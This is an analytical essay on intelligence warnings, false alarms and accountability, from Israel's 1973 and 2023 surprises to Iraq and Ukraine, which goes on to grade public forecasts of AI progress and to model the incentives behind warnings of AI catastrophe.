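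Betts's theory also depends on false alarms dulling attention considerably, but studies of weather warnings have found small cry-wolf effects or none. Presidents and generals may react more strongly than people sheltering from tornadoes, because they have to pay for the response to each false alarm and explain it afterwards, but nobody has measured this. The theory is also convenient for intelligence agencies, because they deserve little blame for failures that are inevitable.

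### Israel's false alarm and miss in 1973

Israel in 1973 is the usual example of a false alarm that led to a miss. That April, intelligence reports suggested that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure and kept the army on higher alert until August. No attack came, and the alert cost about $10 million by the usual estimate, though accounts disagree about how many reservists the army called up, and some of the money paid for equipment it would have bought later anyway.

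The alert may not have been a false alarm. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that he had been bluffing, but some historians think he postponed a real attack. Either way, Zeira had stayed calm and appeared to be right, which gave his opinion more weight in the autumn.

By early October, Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing on Israel's borders. Zeira believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. He therefore took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, and on 5 October he still considered war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, before most of Israel's reservists had reached the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

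Even a low estimate of the risk might have justified calling up the reserves sooner. Egypt had called up and released its own reservists about twenty times that year, so someone with no other evidence might have put the chance that the next call-up would lead to an attack at about 5%. The spring alert had cost Israel $10 million. If mobilising again had cost the same and saved $1 billion, a small part of what the war cost, it would have been worthwhile at any risk above 1%. Full mobilisation would have cost more than the spring alert, but a 5% risk would have justified spending up to five times as much. A better argument against mobilising was that it might provoke a war or make Israel look like the aggressor.

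In April 1974, a commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's supreme court, blamed Zeira for clinging to his theory about Egypt and recommended removing him and three of his subordinates. It also recommended removing Elazar, although he had taken the danger seriously in the spring of 1973. The commission cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, of responsibility, but the public was so angry that she resigned within two weeks.

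It is hard to tell how much the spring alert contributed to the miss. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, places more blame on Zeira, who he says let his superiors believe that secret listening devices in Egypt were working when they were switched off. Anyone who believed this would have taken the lack of news from the devices as strong evidence of peace, with or without the spring alert.

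### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after that attack, the Palestinian group Hamas launched a surprise attack on Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, had known of a Hamas invasion plan since 2018 but did not consider it realistic, according to Michigan Public (2025). Military intelligence obtained attack plans known as "Jericho Wall" in 2022 and also dismissed them as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. In an email quoted in a paper by the American research institute IDA, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, told senior officers that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

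According to Israel National News, an expert committee that reviewed the army's investigations listed six causes of the failure. They included a mistaken view of Hamas and a failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan, but not fatigue from earlier false alarms. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the army itself, like the Agranat Commission, found that Israel had underestimated its enemy, missed warning signs and been unprepared. Analysts can apparently hold on to a reassuring theory even when no recent false alarm has made them cautious.

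Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, resigned in April 2024, and the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, announced his resignation in January 2025. In November 2025 Halevi's successor dismissed Haliva and two other generals from the reserves. The Media Line's *IDF Chief Removes, Censures Senior Commanders in October 7 Accountability Review* calls the dismissals largely symbolic, because several of the officers had already resigned. Haliva's replacement as intelligence chief was reprimanded but kept his post, according to Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*.

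Politicians have been able to delay being held to account. The Agranat Commission reported within six months of the 1973 war, but three years after the Hamas attack Israel still had no state inquiry. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu repeatedly called for an investigation while disputing who should appoint its members (Yonatan 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). A separate panel on the Jericho Wall plan could examine only military officials, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*.

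Netanyahu's position weakened after the October 2026 election. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that on 25 November the new parliament gave preliminary approval to a state inquiry by 65 votes to 50, with three more readings to come. On 4 December, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026), Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state inquiry, provided that it was part of a coalition deal and both sides agreed on the judge. CBS News' *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president* (2026) reports that on 6 December Netanyahu's rival Gadi Eisenkot, who had promised an inquiry, told Israel's president he would present a new government to parliament for approval.

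### 11 September and Iraq

American intelligence agencies made both kinds of error in little more than a year:

| | Al-Qaeda, 2001 | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agencies told the president** | Osama bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States, but not when, where or how | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme |
| **What proved true** | Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September | Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
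| **Main criticism** | Analysts failed to connect scattered clues | Analysts drew firm conclusions from weak and outdated evidence |

The agencies' leaders suffered little for either error. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, stayed for almost three years after 11 September, left in July 2004 citing family reasons, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. The CIA's inspector general wanted the agency to consider disciplining Tenet and other officials over 11 September, but a later director refused. In 2005 the *Washington Post* reported that two army analysts had won performance awards three years in a row, although they had supported the mistaken claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme.

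The CIA as an institution both gained and lost after the attacks of 11 September. US spending on intelligence roughly doubled over the next decade, but in 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence, who took over the CIA director's role as head of all the intelligence agencies.

The Iraq case is weak evidence that governments tolerate false alarms in general. President George W. Bush already favoured confronting Saddam Hussein, and a leader has little reason to punish analysts whose mistake supported his policy. There were also grounds to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and later obstructed inspectors. The analysts would have been much easier to defend if they had said that Iraq probably had some banned weapons, instead of stating it as fact.

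### Accountability ping-pong

If critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it may start warning more readily. This leads to more false alarms, and when other critics attack the agency for those, it becomes reluctant to warn again. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong".

Some history fits this pattern. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American analysts had thought, and that miss made analysts readier to assume the worst in 2002. Israel seems to have overcorrected too. When Sadat offered to visit Jerusalem in November 1977, Mordechai Gur, the army's chief of staff, warned in a newspaper interview that the offer might be cover for another attack, but Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty sixteen months later.

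An agency that only changes how readily it warns exchanges one error for the other. Suppose 100 of 2,000 tense periods end in an attack. The signs of danger vary from one period to the next, but on average they are 1.5 standard deviations stronger before an attack than when nothing happens. The first two rows of the table show what happens if analysts warn at moderate signs of danger or wait for strong ones. In the last two rows, better analysis has widened the gap between the average signs to 2 standard deviations:

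| | Attacks foreseen | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts warn readily | 84 | 16 | 586 |
| Analysts warn reluctantly | 50 | 50 | 127 |
| Better analysts warn readily | 88 | 12 | 403 |
| Better analysts warn reluctantly | 60 | 40 | 76 |

With the original evidence, analysts who warn readily catch 34 more attacks but raise 459 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false alarm. People who disagree about how harmful each error is will disagree about when to warn, but everyone should prefer the better analysts. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want agencies to measure their accuracy and test which methods improve it, perhaps through forecasting tournaments.

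Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much improvement is possible. They also don't measure whether agencies' thresholds move back and forth this way, and examples of a pattern are easy to find after the fact. Warning more readily after a miss can be sensible, because a successful attack is evidence that the danger was greater than analysts thought. More worryingly, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies under constant criticism will make their records harder to check, so that critics have less to use against them.

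False alarms can also reduce trust in later analysts who did not raise them. In August 2013 British intelligence concluded that the Syrian government had very probably used chemical weapons near Damascus. David Cameron, the prime minister, told Parliament that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and Parliament voted against military action. United Nations inspectors soon confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin there. Many members of Parliament had other reasons to oppose another war, but memories of Iraq clearly made Cameron's case harder to argue.

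### The invasion of Ukraine

The memory of Iraq also affected how people received the warnings about Ukraine. From late 2021 the American and British governments publicly warned that Russia might be about to invade, and released an unusual amount of secret intelligence as evidence. In January 2022 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained that such talk was causing panic and hurting the economy. When a widely reported invasion date in mid-February passed without an attack, a Russian spokeswoman mocked Western journalists by asking them for a schedule of future invasions so that she could plan her holidays.

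Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, acknowledged at the United Nations that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. He said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade. Russia invaded a week later, on 24 February, and the warnings did much to restore the reputation of American and British intelligence. If Vladimir Putin had changed his mind in those last few days, perhaps because the warnings had deprived him of surprise, many people would have remembered them as another intelligence failure like the one over Iraq.

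French intelligence had seen much of the same build-up but thought an invasion would be too costly for Russia to attempt. Éric Vidaud, the head of France's military intelligence, left his post at the end of March after seven months. French newspapers linked his departure to inadequate briefings on Ukraine. His defenders said his service was responsible for judging what the Russian army could do, not what Putin intended.

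Other mistakes about Ukraine seem to have gone unpunished. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to escape by road, but he kept his job until 2025. American analysts had expected Russia to capture Kyiv within days. Nobody is publicly known to have lost a job over that forecast, perhaps because people were relieved rather than harmed when it proved wrong.

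### Who keeps score of secret warnings?

The Ukraine warnings were unusual because anyone could check them. Most analysts write for a few officials, and the public may never see their work. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo suggests that the public probably associates intelligence warning with failures such as Pearl Harbor. A disaster exposes the failure to predict it, whereas a false alarm or a successful warning can stay classified for decades.

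Intelligence analysts have reasons both to warn and to stay silent. Public anger after a disaster is a reason to warn, since few outsiders will ever hear about the false alarms. But the few people who do hear about them decide whose reports to read and whom to promote, and they may quickly tire of an analyst who keeps raising alarms. An analyst worried about her next promotion may therefore stay silent, while the head of the agency, who would have to answer to an inquiry, would prefer her to warn.

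Secrecy also lets governments choose what the public sees. The White House did not release its August 2001 briefing about bin Laden until April 2004, under pressure from the commission investigating the September 11 attacks. In October 2002, the CIA quickly published a version of its estimate on Iraq that left out much of the doubt and disagreement in the secret original. Outsiders who judged the analysts by that version would have thought them more certain than they were.

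Even officials with access to every report can't judge the accuracy of vague forecasts. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Researchers can score secret forecasts if analysts state probabilities as numbers. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an evaluation of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and they were more often too cautious than too confident. Fear of blame could explain this caution, since an analyst who says 75% will look less foolish after an error than one who says 95%. Many of the questions may have been fairly easy, so the results do not show that analysts could have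 predicted rare surprises such as 11 September.

### Do alarmists pay for being wrong?

People who warn about national security in public leave a record, but the American political scientist John Mueller argues that they rarely suffer for a bad one. He cites the Harvard professor Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. The decade passed without one, and Allison remained a leading expert, turning next to the risk of war with China. Mueller has also criticised official claims in 2002 that thousands of al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, where the FBI had found no genuine sleeper cells by 2005.

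These alarms were expensive. Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated in 2011 that the extra American spending on domestic security since 2001 would be justified only if it prevented more than four car bombings a day of the kind attempted in Times Square in 2010. That estimate depends on how much damage each attack would do, and it gives little weight to the small chance of a much worse one. Still, the required number of attacks is so high that the spending was very unlikely to be near the right level.

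Mueller (2026) applies the same criticism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He compares earlier prophets of doom with people who see a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. One earlier prophet, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are "more cagey", because if humanity survives the decade, few people will notice, and the alarmists can boast that they were "90 percent right".

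If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% would have no good reason to boast, since someone who said 1% will have made the better forecast. Mueller is right that a forecaster can choose a risk high enough to attract attention but low enough that no likely outcome would discredit it. But survival would be only weak evidence that the 10% was too high, as with any single warning of an unlikely disaster.

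His history has a similar limitation. Morgenthau's claim that nothing could prevent nuclear war was far too strong, but the absence of one since 1945 does not prove that the risk was negligible. Even with a 1% risk each year, the world would have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. Past predictions of human extinction must also look like false alarms, since nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one.

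Mueller also quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". The claim is somewhat at odds with his mockery of people who raised the alarm, because fear of nuclear war is one reason governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Mueller has long argued that the great powers had little desire to fight another world war anyway. If he is right, the alarm was unnecessary, but we can't tell from the peace alone whether he is.

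People who play down threats may escape penalties just as easily. In *The Stupidity of War: American Foreign Policy and the Case for Complacency* (2021), Mueller argued that wars between countries had become rare and that most threats to America were exaggerated. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and the war became the largest in Europe since 1945. It does not seem to have harmed Mueller's reputation, though one war doesn't refute a long-term trend.

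## How accurate have public forecasts about AI been?

Mueller compares people who warn about AI with earlier prophets of doom whose disasters never came. One way to test the comparison is to check how AI forecasts have turned out so far. These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, when it will transform work or research, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Most of the forecasts that anyone can check today are about AI's abilities, and someone who was right about those could still be wrong about catastrophe.

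Overestimating what AI can do isn't necessarily a false alarm, either. Many of the people who did so thought they were announcing good news.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both predictions along with similar ones by Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. These examples show that eminent researchers could be wrong by decades, but the site collects only unsuccessful or unsettled predictions, so it can't show how often predictions about AI fail.

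In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading scans, which is just part of a radiologist's work. He had been too quick to infer the profession's future from what AI would be able to do.

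By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted four as misses, including Hinton's. The other three misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. The only hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

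That rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site looks for the "loudest" predictions, and predictions often get attention by being extreme. Two of the verdicts are also debatable, since Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and Amodei later said his prediction had come true inside Anthropic.

### Progress that came sooner than expected

Researchers who collect forecasts in advance, from many people at once, have mostly found the opposite error. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular dangers answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, graded the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them were about tests of AI, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest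 existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

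Superforecasters clearly did badly on AI. But the four results aren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected in all of them, and one surprise of this kind proves little.

The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. For example, domain experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

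The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month, with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In one early survey, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

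A survey in April and May 2026 quickly went out of date. It asked experts about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. At the time, AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 3.1 hours before the survey had finished.

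### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recounts that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of those problems, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted something like this in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

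The monthly panel did better. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to AIGazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Their question was easier to satisfy because substantial help counted. But a 20% chance is high enough that anyone who took it seriously in 2025 would have prepared for such a result, while someone who knew only the researchers' median of 2054 might not have.

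### Were forecasters always too cautious?

People who follow AI closely have sometimes been about right. For a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. They were volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

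| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

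Two forecasts were too high, three were too low, and one was nearly perfect. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. One reason may be that people can agree about test scores but disagree about how much the tests matter.

Older forecasts have also been mixed in accuracy. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

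Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but early in 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on hard tests. If AI doubles its score from 2% to 4%, a forecaster may expect 6% next, when the same rate of progress would take it to 8%. This mistake is easiest to make on new, hard tests, which are also the ones people most often write forecasting questions about.

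### How close was AI 2027?

In April 2025 former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the next few years. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measures such as test scores and revenue had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development they had expected within a year would take about a year and a half. They predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They also predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, which it slightly exceeded.

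In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, as more data came in. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on what they counted and how they averaged. By then they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about tests in mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from leaving out an early overestimate. They also admitted that China had not merged its AI projects, although it does in the story, and that they had misjudged how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey.

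Lifland and Kokotajlo had a conflict of interest in grading their own predictions, but they had published those predictions with dates beforehand, and they released a spreadsheet that lets anyone redo the calculations. FutureSearch, a more sceptical forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines, also came to think that the story was fairly accurate so far. It had not expected AI to outperform the best coders until 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters called many of the story's predictions "scarily close" to reality and moved that date to 2031, while noting that a story is hard to score.

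*AI 2027* describes what seemed to its authors the single most likely course of events, but many readers took it as a confident prediction of superintelligence in 2027. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the next thirty years considers 2027 the most likely year, yet thinks the event will probably happen later. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that they also had to fill in details they knew were unlikely, such as the goals the AIs develop in the story, to which he gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

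### Changing dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which the two men thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Some of the early dates are rough reconstructions:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
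|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the January dates as a long postponement, and critics treated them as an embarrassment. The newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median date in the new one, but Kokotajlo had still moved his date back by more than two years.

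Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence appears, but some can be criticized for repeatedly revising theirs in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times in a row by the end of 2022, and Lifland did so five times between 2021 and April 2025. Both seem to have reacted too slowly to the evidence, like economists who revise their growth forecasts in small steps.

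The dates soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was getting better at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo moved his forecast of when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecasts changed much more on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028.

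Their main evidence was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic using internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo is often accused of exaggerating, but he had apparently been too cautious. His version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

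The evidence has weak points. METR's figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. A figure of 1.1 would mean that AI had hardly sped anything up. The 80% was explicitly a guess. METR also removed from the public report the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the speed-up, so outsiders can't check it. But Lifland and colleagues had other reasons for their new dates, including several simple projections of recent trends that put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

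Other forecasters changed their minds in the same month. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. It also notes that many people remain sceptical. These revisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because many of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report.

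Most experts on the monthly panel expect AGI to take longer. In spring 2026 their median date was 2050, assuming it comes this century, which they thought 80% likely. They used a different definition of AGI and answered before the METR report, but those differences can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The panel's date is 24 years away, and so was the median in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. But researchers in 2016 put it 45 years away, so the habit can't explain every forecast.

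In 2025 Anthropic predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would be clearly wrong by mid-2027, but that AI would by then be speeding up research engineering at AI companies about twofold.

### Grading sceptics and everyone else

Sceptics make forecasts too, and fewer people seem to check them. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu reviews the predictions of the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Luu starts with a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. From 2024 to 2025, revenue grew by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. All three grew faster in the first half of 2026.

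Luu admits that someone could defend Zitron's claim that Meta is dying by saying it hasn't died yet. The claim has no deadline, so it is as hard to refute as Ehrlich's that metal prices would rise "eventually". Luu therefore also checks Zitron's reasoning, and finds it poor. For example, Zitron relied on an outside company's estimate that fewer people were using Facebook, when Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. Luu says he has no special financial stake in AI, but he judged Zitron in hindsight and picked only one prominent sceptic, whose errors are no more representative of sceptics than Musk's are of people who expect rapid progress.

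Todd's October 2026 comparison covers more people. Looking back over 18 months, he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had done somewhat better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast a revenue rate of only $38 billion for the top company that September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

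The apparent conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's verdict on company leaders comes mostly from how forecasts are graded. If a leader predicts a result in six months and it takes twelve, yes-or-no grading counts it as a miss. But the panel's experts made a much larger error when they expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro about five years later than it did.

Todd graded his own forecasts as well as other people's. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, so he has some stake in the conclusion that AI is moving fast.

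The choice of period matters more than Todd's motives. Judging forecasters during 18 months of very rapid progress favours anyone who always expects rapid progress, just as judging them only after disasters favours anyone who always predicts disaster. A comparison made in 1985 would have favoured the sceptics. Even in this period, most forecasters were right to be cautious about the economy as a whole. They expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

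### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to catastrophe?

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that does not necessarily mean they underestimated the danger too.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, with more accurate forecasters about as worried about extinction as less accurate ones. The test wasn't very sensitive, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI and participants differed little in accuracy.

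The four AI results are some evidence for the domain experts' view of AI, because the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to one. But all four reflect faster progress in language models, so a ratio nearer three to one is more reasonable. The results are evidence about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will escape human control.

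Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which should worry people who already think powerful AI is dangerous but needn't worry those who think people will keep control of it however capable it becomes. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

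## How do rewards and penalties shape public talk of AI risk?

Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but people immediately judge anyone who warns of one as wise, foolish or selling something. For warnings of extinction, these early judgements may be the only ones that matter.

### The private threshold for extinction

A forecaster's private warning threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which she benefits from warning, is (A + R)/(A + R + M + H), where A is her penalty for a false alarm, R her credit for rightly staying calm, M her penalty for a miss and H her credit for a hit. If everyone dies, nobody is left to blame or credit her, so M and H are zero. If she would face any penalty for a false alarm, her threshold is then 100%, and she does best to keep quiet however likely extinction is.

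The social threshold is far lower. Suppose a precaution costs $1 trillion and is certain to prevent extinction. Even if each of eight billion lives is worth only $1 million, the precaution is worth buying at any extinction risk above one in 8,000.

The forecaster also wants to survive, but one person's warning changes the odds very little. If hers lowered her risk of dying by one in a million and she valued her life at $10 million, that reduction would be worth $10 to her.

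This calculation leaves out what people think of her as soon as she speaks. Let G be the value of that immediate reaction, positive if she gains attention, money or respect and negative if she mostly gets ridicule. With M and H at zero, warning pays when

G > (1 − p)(A + R), or p > 1 − G/(A + R).

If A + R is 1 and G is 0.5, her threshold is 50%. If G is 0.95, it falls to 5%, and if G is above 1, she gains by warning even if she thinks there is no danger. If G is negative, she should never warn. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction and no date may never be penalized for a false alarm, so A is close to zero too. Unless people reward her for staying calm, she gains by warning a friendly audience and loses by warning a hostile one, almost regardless of the true probability.

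M and H still matter for the many possible AI disasters that would leave survivors to assign blame and credit, but the incentives are most distorted for the worst outcome.

### What do people gain by warning about AI?

The most visible reward is attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). But resigning was an unreliable way to become famous. More senior people had been saying much the same since 2023 to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days.

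Attention also brings attacks. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) put "AI researcher" in quotation marks and noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

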